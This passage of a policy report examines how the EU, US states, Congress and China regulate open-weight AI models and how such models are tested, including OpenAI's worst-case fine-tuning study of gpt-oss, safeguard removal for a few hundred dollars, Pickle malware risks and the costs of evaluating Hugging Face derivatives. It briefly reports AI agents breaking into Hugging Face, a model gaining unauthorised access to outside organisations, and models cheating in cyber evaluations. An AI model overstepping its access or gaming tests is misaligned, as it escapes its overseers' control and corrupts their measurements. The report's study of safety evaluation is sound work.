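The Commission defends the high threshold as a way to let companies build on existing models without excessive paperwork, which is sensible for most of them. A hospital that tunes a model on its own notes shouldn't need the same documentation as the company that trained it. But the threshold has almost nothing to do with how dangerous a change is. The reported removal of Kimi K2.5's safeguards cost less than $500 in compute, about 1/28,000 of what the original training would cost at the same rental price.

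Gomes is right that this threshold excludes the modifications that matter most for safety, but lowering it wouldn't help much. A threshold of one part in 28,000 would cover many harmless projects, and an attacker could stay below it by using fewer examples. Someone removing safeguards to commit a crime is also unlikely to file the required paperwork. Rules on how people use a model would suit the hospital better, and criminal law already applies to the fraudster.

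### Amendments and enforcement in 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through Regulation 2026/1744 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). According to Your AI Reference's *EU AI Act omnibus political agreement*, the amendments did not change the core duties for providers of general-purpose models. They do affect open and fine-tuned models through the Act's rules on "high-risk" uses, such as some medical and hiring tools, which apply regardless of how much compute the underlying model took to train. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments postpone many of these duties to 2027 and 2028 and give the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement. For now, the EU is enforcing the rules that apply based on a model's training compute, while many of the rules that could cover a hospital's fine-tuned model have not yet taken effect.

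Enforcement against model providers began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). They went to more than 30 companies and covered safety, security and copyright (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). The Commission hasn't published the full list of recipients, so outsiders can't tell how many of them develop open-weight models. One office can manage requests to about 30 companies, but the same approach wouldn't work for the makers of 151,448 Qwen derivatives.

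The first dispute over the law's scope concerns closed developers. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and a recent Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, the AI Office found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and demanded more. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews reporting, adds that legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies at all.

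The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A legal analysis on the Chinese business site Huxiu, *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), argues that the agents fell into this gap because OpenAI was still testing the model and had no plan to release it. The Commission can counter that developers must notify it of a systemic-risk model while they are still building it, and that it treats a model as being on the market if a company uses it internally for work that is essential to a product. An agent that writes a company's production code might meet that description, but it is harder to argue that a model under evaluation does.

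### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", which have trained or begun to train a broadly capable model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report with basic information whenever they release such a model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. "Large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also publish and follow a safety framework. The law protects employees who report dangers.

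New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that the law also sets a $500 million revenue threshold and imposes similar duties, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The state has already opened its register of large developers. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Huxiu's analysis says SB 315 explicitly covers developing models as well as releasing them, although the main disclosures still depend on release. The law might therefore have applied to an incident like the July break-in, on which the EU's position is uncertain.

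The penalties are small for companies of this size. The three states cap them at $1 million to $3 million, according to *A view from DC*, a column from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

California makes no exception for open weights. Its law defines deploying a model as making it available to others for use, modification or copying, which closely matches publishing the weights. But the duties apply only to frontier models, not to a frontier developer's other releases. OpenAI is a large developer, but its gpt-oss-120b took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, less than a thirtieth of the threshold. The same company can therefore be required to publish a risk assessment for its closed flagship model but nothing for a smaller model that anyone can download and alter.

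The treatment of fine-tuning is less clear. The 10²⁶ operations include the original training run plus any later fine-tuning that "the developer" applies to an earlier model. This stops a company from splitting one large project into several small ones. But if a start-up spends $1,000 tuning another company's open-weight model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, a literal reader could add the original training to the start-up's total and call it a frontier developer. It is more natural to count only the start-up's own operations, since it didn't carry out the original training. Either way, the start-up would avoid the heavier duties because its revenue would fall below the threshold.

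### Proposals in Washington

Congress had passed no comparable federal law by early December 2026. The White House set up a voluntary review of new models after an executive order of 2 June. In August, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cited three people familiar with the plan, who said it would focus on the best American models and leave out open-weight ones. The White House had still not published the framework in September.

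The exemption makes little difference for Chinese models. A voluntary American scheme couldn't have compelled Moonshot to take part, and government testers examined Kimi K3 anyway. The exemption matters more for American developers of open-weight models, such as Amazon, which can't withdraw a model if a reviewer finds a problem after its release. An administration that wanted to review only a few models would have good reason to include these developers' models.

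The most detailed proposal is a House bill. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a broad draft called the Great American AI Act. Its main duties applied to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The draft would also have blocked state rules for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that this could cover all three state frontier laws. In July, Obernolte introduced a separate bill on frontier models, which Restrepo (2026) identifies as H.R. 9925 in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*.

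The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) keeps the 10²⁶ threshold and adds tests of revenue and spending. A "large" developer must have had more than $50 million in revenue over the past three years and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. A "very large" one must have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether they follow it. Very large ones would also face assessments by organisations that the Commerce Department licenses. The lower revenue figure would cover more start-ups than the June draft, but a company with billions in investment and no sales would still be exempt because a developer has to meet both tests.

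Several of the bill's definitions matter for open weights:

- Publishing the weights of a model counts as a possible "substantial modification", alongside adding a feature or letting customers fine-tune it. A developer that has tested a model for use through its API may therefore have to assess the risk again before letting people download it.
- "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Since deploying a model includes giving it to others to modify, a developer would probably have to consider what foreseeable tampering could do.
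- Information that people can already find elsewhere doesn't count towards the risk, unless the other source is itself an AI model of this general kind. A company couldn't excuse dangerous answers by pointing out that an open-weight rival gives them too.
- The duty to protect weights from theft applies only to weights that aren't public.

One weakness of the bill is that the responsible official at the Commerce Department would have to review the thresholds every two years but could only raise them. The official is supposed to consider improvements in algorithms, which are normally a reason to lower the threshold because they allow the same capability with less compute. If a future Kimi model reached a dangerous level of capability with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, the department couldn't bring it under the law without a new act of Congress.

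A draft bill by Senate negotiators would apply to models with the most advanced capabilities, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as developers of such models. The bill would override state laws, require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and let the government block an unsafe release, subject to a challenge in court. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, so it was unclear whether the bill would cover an open-weight model half a year behind those companies' models. A separate Senate bill by Brian Schatz and Mark Warner, introduced on 24 September, would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills.

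The newest proposal is the SAFE AI Act by Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. Their outline, announced in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), would require safety frameworks and incident reports from frontier laboratories and give the government emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. They released a full discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Unlike the Senate negotiators, the three sponsors would let states adopt stronger rules. States could then regulate modifiers or public services themselves, although so far no state frontier law targets them.

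Unlike these laws, a draft statute by the policy writer Dean W. Ball treats anyone who fine-tunes a model's weights as the developer of the resulting model, however little compute they use. This makes it easy to identify who is responsible for a derivative. It would also legally make developers of many thousands of hobbyists and small companies, so the duties would have to be light or begin only when a model is dangerous or widely used.

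### China registers services

China's main rules cover services offered to the public. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to anyone who provides text, images, sound or video from generative AI to people in mainland China. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025, and the number has grown since. This count isn't comparable with the number of models on Hugging Face, because a service can use several models or share one with other services.

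A start-up that spends $10 tuning Qwen and opens a chatbot to the Chinese public may have to register, while in Europe or California the same start-up would have no duties as a model developer. China's regulator can also order a service to change or stop. These powers make small companies easier to oversee, but the assessment mainly checks whether the service produces content that China prohibits, and it wasn't designed to find out whether a model can build a working cyberattack.

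The rules leave out organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A hospital can therefore run a fine-tuned model internally without registering it. Moonshot has to comply when it offers a Kimi chatbot to Chinese users, but publishing the same model's weights for developers abroad doesn't fit the definition of a domestic public service. China's registration system does little to oversee the models that matter most to testers in Washington and London.

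### Who falls outside each regime

| Regime | Status in early December 2026 | Developers outside it |
|---|---|---|
| EU, basic duties | The Commission has enforced them since August 2026 | Almost all modifiers; makers of small or specialised models. Open-source providers have fewer duties |
| EU, systemic risk | The same | Developers below 10²⁵ FLOP, unless the Commission designates their model; possibly those testing a model before release |
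| California, SB 53 | In force | Developers below 10²⁶ operations; those with revenue of $500 million or less have lighter duties |
| New York, RAISE Act | Starts in January 2027 | Developers with revenue of $500 million or less, for the main duties |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Starts in 2027, audits in 2028 | Smaller developers, for the audits |
| White House review | Voluntary | Developers of open-weight models, according to press reports; anyone who declines |
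| FRONTIER Act | House bill | Developers below 10²⁶ operations; for the main duties, also those with little revenue or spending |
| Senate negotiators' draft | No text by mid-September | Developers of all but the most advanced models |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Developers outside the frontier |
| China, service registration | In force | Developers that only publish weights; organisations that use models internally; services offered only abroad |

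## How should an open-weight model be tested before its release?

Developers can't test every derivative of an open-weight model, but before release they can test the most dangerous version they can build. They modify the base model as a capable attacker would, measure what it can then do, and treat the result as an upper limit on what any derivative could do. That limit holds only if nobody puts more effort into modifying the model than the testers did. OpenAI ran this kind of test on gpt-oss in 2025, and Thinking Machines Lab ran a similar study of its Inkling models in 2026. Few other developers have published anything comparable.

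### One test for a whole family

Qwen alone has more than 150,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, and most of their makers weren't trying to build anything dangerous. A version that skilled people have deliberately trained for cyberattacks should be better at them than nearly all of those derivatives. If that version is still not skilled enough to be dangerous, testers have good reason to skip the others.

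A little notation makes the reasoning exact. Let C(d) be how well a derivative d performs a dangerous task, and let E be a budget of money, skill, data and tools. The worst case, W(E), is the highest score anyone could reach by modifying the base model within that budget. By definition,

C(d) ≤ W(E) for every derivative d made within budget E.

Testers never observe W(E) directly. They try some modifications, and the best score they get, T, can't be higher than W(E). T is therefore a lower bound on the worst case, but testers use it as an upper bound. This is reasonable if they searched well enough for T to be close to W(E). OpenAI acknowledges the problem in the gpt-oss model card, writing that its hacking results "likely represent lower bounds on model capability".

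A developer can allow for this error by leaving a margin between T and the level it considers unacceptable. Tse and colleagues recommend more cautious triggers for open-weight models than for closed ones, whose filters and access limits can reduce the risk.

Testers have to start by removing the model's refusals, because attackers will do the same. According to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a November update on technical safeguards, researchers have reversed tamper-resistant training with fewer than 100 examples. Many developers reported only how often the released version refused harmful requests, which shows little about what the model and its modified versions can do.

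### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make gpt-oss-120b as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity before OpenAI released it. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, strong training infrastructure and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, and who could collect specialised data but couldn't train an equally good model from scratch. That budget is more than 800 times the $1,200 that someone reportedly needed to remove GLM-5.3's safeguards. The study didn't cover AI self-improvement, a third danger that OpenAI tracks, because gpt-oss was far from the threshold and a little extra training seemed unlikely to change that.

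The researchers first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with harmful requests. Its refusals fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general scientific ability. For biology, they then trained it to search the web while reasoning and to answer questions from public and internal datasets. They also trained it to find errors that OpenAI's o3 had inserted into laboratory protocols, because early experiments showed that gpt-oss was furthest behind human experts at this task.

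One biology test consisted of long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified model scored above the experts' baseline of about 20 per cent. A developer who tested only the released version would have recorded no ability. But on debugging laboratory protocols, the modified model also scored below the experts.

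OpenAI mainly compared the modified gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had already judged to be below its "High" threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four internal biology tests and did worse on the other three. In separate tests with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 on average. It was 3 to 5 points ahead of the open-weight DeepSeek R1-0528, which also had a web browser.

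The cybersecurity training achieved less. The researchers trained the model on 264 hacking competition challenges and kept professional-level challenges for the final test. Its score on that test rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. No model completed an attack on any of five simulated networks without help. Most of the failures came from misjudging time limits, misusing tools or giving up on promising approaches, rather than from a lack of hacking knowledge.

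Repeated attempts would help an attacker. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve three-quarters of the professional ones. That many tries may be practical for someone searching published code for flaws on their own computers, but would probably deter an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even the modified model didn't reach High in either area. The findings contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

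Three outside reviewers also examined the method. One of them, METR (2025), made 17 recommendations, all of which had to be feasible within 14 business days. By METR's count, OpenAI fully implemented five of the six most urgent, including one to add training data for debugging protocols. METR was not asked to judge whether OpenAI should release the model.

The sixth called for clear criteria for what counts as High, which OpenAI only partly provided. It told METR it had set biology thresholds in advance, but didn't share them or explain how it chose them. Readers can therefore follow most of the experiment but can't check the limit the model had to stay below. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its review. METR removed one reference to a confidential draft at OpenAI's request, though it says its conclusions didn't change.

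### How the ceiling can fail

The budget in such a test is set for one attacker who starts from the base model, but modifications can build on each other. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively and then publishes the new weights, which was outside OpenAI's threat model. The next person could start from the start-up's version and do only the last step. Anyone who puts more effort into retraining a model than its testers did should therefore repeat the worst-case test before publishing the new weights.

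The testers may also have lacked useful data. Wallace and colleagues describe their training sets as relatively small, with no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI had also cut several biology-related datasets by about half when it originally trained gpt-oss, and the researchers didn't restore the missing material, though an attacker could. They doubt that restoring it would bring quick gains, because gpt-oss did about as well in biology as OpenAI's o4-mini, which had no such cut. But they list the omission as one way they might have underestimated the model.

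Better tools can raise a model's abilities without any change to the weights, so a test limited to fine-tuning will miss those gains. OpenAI gave gpt-oss a browser and a terminal for running commands. Earlier research had got better results by splitting a task among several agents and tracking their progress. Specialised security software could also help.

Pre-release tests can also miss what a model could do after being merged with another. The US telecommunications agency NTIA lists merging among the techniques that change a model without new data, along with two ways of making models smaller. Compression usually reduces a model's abilities, but a merge may combine the strengths of two models. A capability ceiling measured for one model family doesn't cover what a model from another family adds. Most merges stay within a family because the common methods need models with the same internal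 layout. Even within a family, someone could merge two derivatives whose makers had each improved one ability more than the testers had.

Attackers' methods also improve after a model's weights are published. An attacker today could fine-tune gpt-oss on answers from Kimi K3.1 Pro, which didn't exist when OpenAI ran its study. Few would have a reason to unless they needed a model that fits on a single chip, since they could otherwise use the stronger model directly. An old estimate of the most attackers could get a model to do becomes less reliable over time, but it also matters less once better open models are available. If the model is still among the best, the developer can repeat the test when a new method appears. The developer can't recall the weights after a bad result, but it can warn defenders.

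The ceiling applies only to the abilities that the testers measured, not to a derivative's behaviour, so the derivative's developer still has to test it for its intended job. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of derivatives that check texts against written content policies. Its technical report cites the worst-case study and adds tests of how well the derivatives classify texts. The larger one classified a text correctly under several policies at once only 46.3 per cent of the time.

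### Who else has tested this way

The clearest successor to OpenAI's study is from Thinking Machines Lab. The company released the weights of its first model, Inkling, in July 2026, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). It fine-tuned its models to bring out their worst-case capabilities and had four independent organisations test them. NVIDIA, which also hosts Inkling, describes tests of versions whose refusals had been suppressed. Pre-release tests covered areas including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception and sabotage.

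Thinking Machines concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models already pose. It also asked whether a model that is no more capable than its rivals might still be easier to misuse, which benchmark scores don't measure. Inkling can handle more than text, and the company sells a service for customising it. Either might have made a harmful capability more accessible.

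Meta took a narrower approach with Code World Model, an open-weight programming model with 32 billion weights. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares it with Qwen3-Coder, Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b. Code World Model solved 10 of 40 professional-level hacking challenges, and the others solved between 7 and 11. None of the four fully broke into any of ten practice machines. Code World Model's biology scores were at or below those of the other models, and Meta judged the release unlikely to add meaningful risk.

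Meta didn't fine-tune the model to cause harm, though it plans to explore this in future evaluations. It assumed a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. This is hard to defend, because one expert can remove a model's safeguards and post the result for everyone else. Refusals may also have distorted the comparison. Meta noticed that gpt-oss sometimes gave general advice about a challenge without trying to solve it. Fine-tuning might have changed this behavior.

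Other developers have published less. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Z.ai released no safety framework for GLM-5.2. SaferAI, a nonprofit, then tested the published model and found that it refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it was given, so an attacker would not have needed to tamper with it. Z.ai has since helped to write the framework by Tse and colleagues, which provides a standard for judging its next release.

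In July 2025, *The Safety Gap Toolkit* found no public evidence that the leading developers of open-weight models tested them rigorously for safety. The broadest review since then is *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (2026), from the American research organisation RAND. In it, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues argue that existing tests, designed mostly for closed models, miss risks specific to open weights. They propose four practices, labelled PE1 to PE4, which they call proportional evaluation. They then checked 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026 against these practices. One family met all four, and most met none.

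The RAND review ended before Inkling's release, and its headline count gives every family equal weight, however capable the models are. A missing worst-case test matters much more for the next Kimi than for a small translation model. Still, only one of the 37 families had such a test, so the practice was far from normal. Özcan and colleagues warned in 2025 that, without a common standard, one company could freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

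### Marginal risk depends on the baseline

OpenAI, Meta and Thinking Machines all justified their releases partly by comparing them with models that people could already download. They were judging marginal risk, which the first full *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) defines as the amount by which releasing a model's weights raises or lowers a risk compared with existing alternatives, such as closed models or other technologies. The report describes a broad consensus that marginal risk is the right way to assess openness.

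The case for it is straightforward. If criminals can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one costs legitimate users something and barely slows the criminals down. But the answer depends on the alternative the developer chooses, as OpenAI's biology results show:

| Baseline for the modified gpt-oss | Result in biology | What the release seems to add |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528, an open model | 3 to 5 points ahead in SecureBio's tests | A little |
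| All open models available by August 2025 | At least one came close on most tests | Very little |
| o3, a closed model | About equal or worse | Almost nothing, if attackers can get past o3's safeguards |
| Human experts | Better at long-form questions, worse at debugging protocols | A good deal, for someone with no other AI model |

OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, then added Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, two more Chinese models that came out during the study. The comparison with these two led OpenAI to conclude that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do. The same weights would have looked somewhat riskier if OpenAI had finished a few weeks earlier.

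A fair comparison would also require tampering with the other models. OpenAI fine-tuned only its own model for harm, so it underestimated what an attacker could do with the others. That error made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, which is safer than making it look less dangerous. Meta tampered with none of its four models, so the direction of the error in its comparison is unclear.

Closed models are a poor baseline if attackers can't easily use them. OpenAI tested a version of o3 without refusals, to represent someone who gets past the safeguards or splits a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. This may overstate what an outsider could get from o3, which makes gpt-oss look less risky by comparison. The problem is larger for Kimi K3.1 Pro, because its closest match in network attacks, Mythos 5, was available only to selected organisations. The open release adds no capability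 beyond that of Mythos 5, but it may add a great deal to what an ordinary criminal could use the day before.

Whether a model looks like an advance also depends on which countries' models it is compared with. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model in Raschka's comparison, looks like an advance only if Chinese models are left out. Some American companies might leave them out when choosing a supplier, but an attacker has no such reason to do so.

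The most serious objection is that small increases in risk add up. If a rule lets developers release any model that scores up to 3 points above the best open model on a 100-point test of a dangerous skill, ten releases could raise the best open score by 30 points without breaking the rule. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and say that developers should consider absolute risk too. A developer would then set a capability limit and not release a model that exceeds it, even if the model is only slightly better than those already open.

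Such a limit is hard to keep once a competitor has crossed it, because holding back then protects almost nobody. It is most useful when applied to the developer about to release the most capable open-weight model so far, since that company's decision sets the baseline for everyone else. The proposed FRONTIER Act is stricter and wouldn't let a developer excuse its model's dangerous answers by pointing to a rival model that gives them too.

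### Hosted access before the weights

A developer can gather more evidence by offering the model through its own service before publishing the weights, which Casper and colleagues call staged deployment. During the hosted stage, the developer can watch for unexpected uses, improve the safeguards, and change or cancel the plan to publish. This depends on keeping the weights private, so giving them only to approved researchers, as Meta did with LLaMA, is no substitute.

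Outside testers can use the hosted stage to run capability tests and look for jailbreaks. If the developer offers fine-tuning as a service, testers can also run some tampering evaluations without holding the weights. How much they can test depends on the developer's cooperation. Moonshot, for example, could have avoided the limits on the government tests of Kimi K3 by giving the testers a secure copy of the weights.

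The stage also has to last long enough. Kimi K3's weights came out eleven days after its hosted launch, according to Keenable's *Thirteen open-weight models over 30B now ship permissively*. OpenAI had allowed 14 business days, nearly three weeks, just to act on its reviewers' suggestions about gpt-oss. Eleven days is enough to run existing benchmarks, but probably not to collect specialised data, train a worst-case version and have outsiders check the work. The governments' testers were still updating their preliminary results more than two weeks after the weights came out.

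Monitoring users while the developer hosts the model can't replace the worst-case test, no matter how long it lasts. People who plan to misuse the model have a good reason to wait for the weights, because the developer can see their requests until then. Seeing little misuse during the hosted stage is therefore weak evidence that the open version will be safe.

Announcing the publication date in advance, as Moonshot did, makes it harder to act on bad results. Özcan and colleagues propose opening models in tiers, each depending on a risk assessment and demonstrated safety. Thinking Machines came closer to this with Inkling-Small, a lighter model it previewed in July. According to Axios, the company planned to release the weights after testing. The developer should state beforehand which result would make it keep the weights private, because otherwise such a condition doesn't mean much.

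## How much of the long tail can evaluation cover?

Hugging Face already scans almost every uploaded file for malicious code. Tests of what models can do, or whether they refuse harmful requests, cover far fewer models. Giving every public model one demanding test would cost about $1.4 billion in computing alone, and government institutes have so far assessed dozens of models. Nobody will test most derivatives individually, so the coverage of evaluation depends on which models testers choose and how far a result for one model applies to related models.

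### The price of one test

In July 2026 AISI published the cost of running the simulated network attack it used to compare open and closed models. One attempt of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. Each model had ten attempts, so the whole test costs about $460 for a model priced like GLM-5.2.

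| What to test | Number | Cost at GLM-5.2's price | Cost at DeepSeek V4-Pro's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model families in RAND's review, one model each | 37 | $17,000 | $440 |
| The most-downloaded 1.5 per cent of repositories on Hugging Face | 44,400 | $20 million | $530,000 |
| All public repositories on Hugging Face | 2.96 million | $1.4 billion | $35 million |

Testing the roughly 2,500 new repositories that appear each day would add more than $1.1 million a day to the cost at GLM-5.2's price, and that would pay for only one test of one danger. AISI's 70 shorter hacking tasks could use up to 875 million tokens per model, adding up to about $400, and neither test covers biology, deception or refusals.

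These totals only give a sense of scale. Most repositories don't contain a model that could attempt the test. Embedding models and image generators, for example, can't type commands. Many other repositories hold compressed copies of the same model. A sensible programme would exclude all of these first, so the figure for the whole site is much too high in that respect.

Other omissions make the totals too low. The prices come from services that run one model for many customers at once. Few derivatives are available that way, so a tester would have to download each one and load it onto rented chips for a single test. The totals also leave out the time of the specialists who design the tasks and of the staff who read the records of the attempts, which is necessary because a model can sometimes score points without doing the work. In July, AISI reported cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber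 capability. A worst-case test like OpenAI's costs even more, because the testers first have to train each model to be dangerous.

The dollar amounts could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The ratio between the rows is more reliable because it doesn't depend on what a test costs. There are 80,000 times as many repositories as families in RAND's review.

### File scans reach almost everything

The least demanding checks scan a model's files without running the model. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the site scans every file for malware each time somebody uploads a new version. In October 2025 it also began showing results from VirusTotal, a file-checking service, next to each file (VirusTotal, 2025). Protect AI scans the site too, and its *4M Models Scanned* reports that the company had checked 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories by 1 April 2025.

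Protect AI found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models. The company flags anything that could run code on the user's computer, whatever the code's purpose, so a flagged model isn't necessarily malicious. Protect AI also sells security software, so it has little reason to keep the number low.

Much of the danger comes from a file format called Pickle. A Pickle file is a list of instructions that the programming language Python follows to rebuild the model in memory. An attacker can add an instruction that runs any command on the user's machine as the model loads. Newer formats such as Safetensors avoid this by holding only data, but Pickle is still in use. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found Pickle files in 9.3 per cent of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, including some from OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM.

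Even here, coverage is incomplete and the warnings are unreliable. Of the 9,544 Pickle files in the study, 685 had no valid scan result from Hugging Face. The site had labelled 21 files unsafe, but Qin and colleagues count all 21 as harmless. When they ran the site's scanner, PickleScan, on these 706 files, it wrongly flagged 177, or 25.1 per cent. These files aren't a random sample of the site, so the overall false-positive rate may differ.

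File scans protect the person who downloads a model, but they don't show how the model answers. A model fine-tuned to write phishing emails and saved as Safetensors could pass every scan.

### The Open LLM Leaderboard

Hugging Face also ran a very broad programme that tested models by asking them questions, the Open LLM Leaderboard. Hugging Face started it because developers were using prompts and settings that made their own models look better. The leaderboard gave every model the same questions in the same order. At its height, about 300,000 people used it each month, according to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*.

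Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard covered less than 1 per cent of the repositories on the site. The *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive* lists about 7,260 entries from the first version, which ran until June 2024. The second version had results for 4,576 models when it stopped taking submissions on 13 March 2025 (Kearns, 2026, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*). The total of roughly 11,800 fits the "over 11K models" that Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* gives as the final count. Protect AI had scanned 1.41 million Hugging Face repositories by around March 2025.

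According to Kearns, its creators gave obsolescence, not money, as their reason for closing it. Models were improving at reasoning and at acting as agents, and its six benchmarks assessed neither. The creators had already replaced the original benchmarks once, when scores bunched together at the top. Such bunching is common. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites an analysis by Akhtar and colleagues in which 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks no longer separated the best models well.

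A benchmark in this state can still serve as a coarse filter, which may be all that testers need for the long tail. Someone sorting through 10,000 derivatives wants to know which few hundred are capable enough to deserve a closer look, and doesn't need the exact order of the top ten. So overseers lost a useful filter when the leaderboard closed, even though it measured general ability and didn't test refusals or dangerous skills.

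The remaining leaderboards are more specialised. The day after the closure, burtenshaw listed several in a post on the site and welcomed the chance to spread the work instead of relying on one company. One reader replied angrily that these leaderboards mostly rank the big providers' models, so hobbyists have nowhere to compare their own. That is a fair complaint as far as oversight is concerned, because nobody else tests hobbyists' models.

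### What government institutes and academics manage

Deep testing covers far fewer models. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says the British institute evaluated over 30 models in its first two years. Its American counterpart, CAISI, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. That figure counts evaluations, so a model that the centre tested twice may appear twice. (NIST, the standards agency to which CAISI belongs, has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.)

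Only a small part of this work concerned open-weight models. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* counts five CAISI reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025. It also says Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to get a standalone assessment from AISI, whose publications had covered only American systems until this year. Closed developers invite the institutes to test their models and sign agreements with them, which probably explains some of the imbalance. But lack of access is a weak reason for it, because testers can download open-weight models without asking anyone.

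More money would help. The Just Security article argues that CAISI is underfunded for the work it already has, and that $60 million a year would pay for a solid testing operation, including regular evaluations of Chinese models. If all of that money went to computing, it would pay to run AISI's network test on about 130,000 models, or 4 per cent of the repositories on Hugging Face, but would leave nothing for staff to interpret the results.

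Some delays have nothing to do with budgets. A former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release. The results then sat inside the Commerce Department for months because its leaders couldn't decide what to do with them, and by then anyone who wanted the model had it.

Academic studies are no larger. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), a self-described large-scale audit of safety behaviour, covers 21 models. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) collected details of 834,963 models on Hugging Face and narrowed them to 49,982 made with low-rank fine-tuning or other methods that train only a small set of numbers. It used that list only to find the five most common base model families, tuning methods and datasets. It then tested models with 7 to 8 billion weights, because testing larger ones or more combinations would have cost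 too much.

Companies that offer open-weight models to customers don't necessarily test them either. According to Just Security, Microsoft's documentation says that models it doesn't sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft" and leaves customers to assess the models' safety.

### What a random sample can show

Testers can learn something about millions of models from a few thousand, if they choose those few thousand at random. Suppose that a share p of all models has a certain fault. The chance that n randomly chosen models are all free of it is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get a limit with 95 per cent confidence, testers find the value of p at which a completely clean sample would turn up only 5 per cent of the time:

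(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If 3,000 randomly chosen models all pass, testers can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 models have the fault. At $460 a model, computing for the sample would cost $1.4 million, a thousandth of the cost of testing every model.

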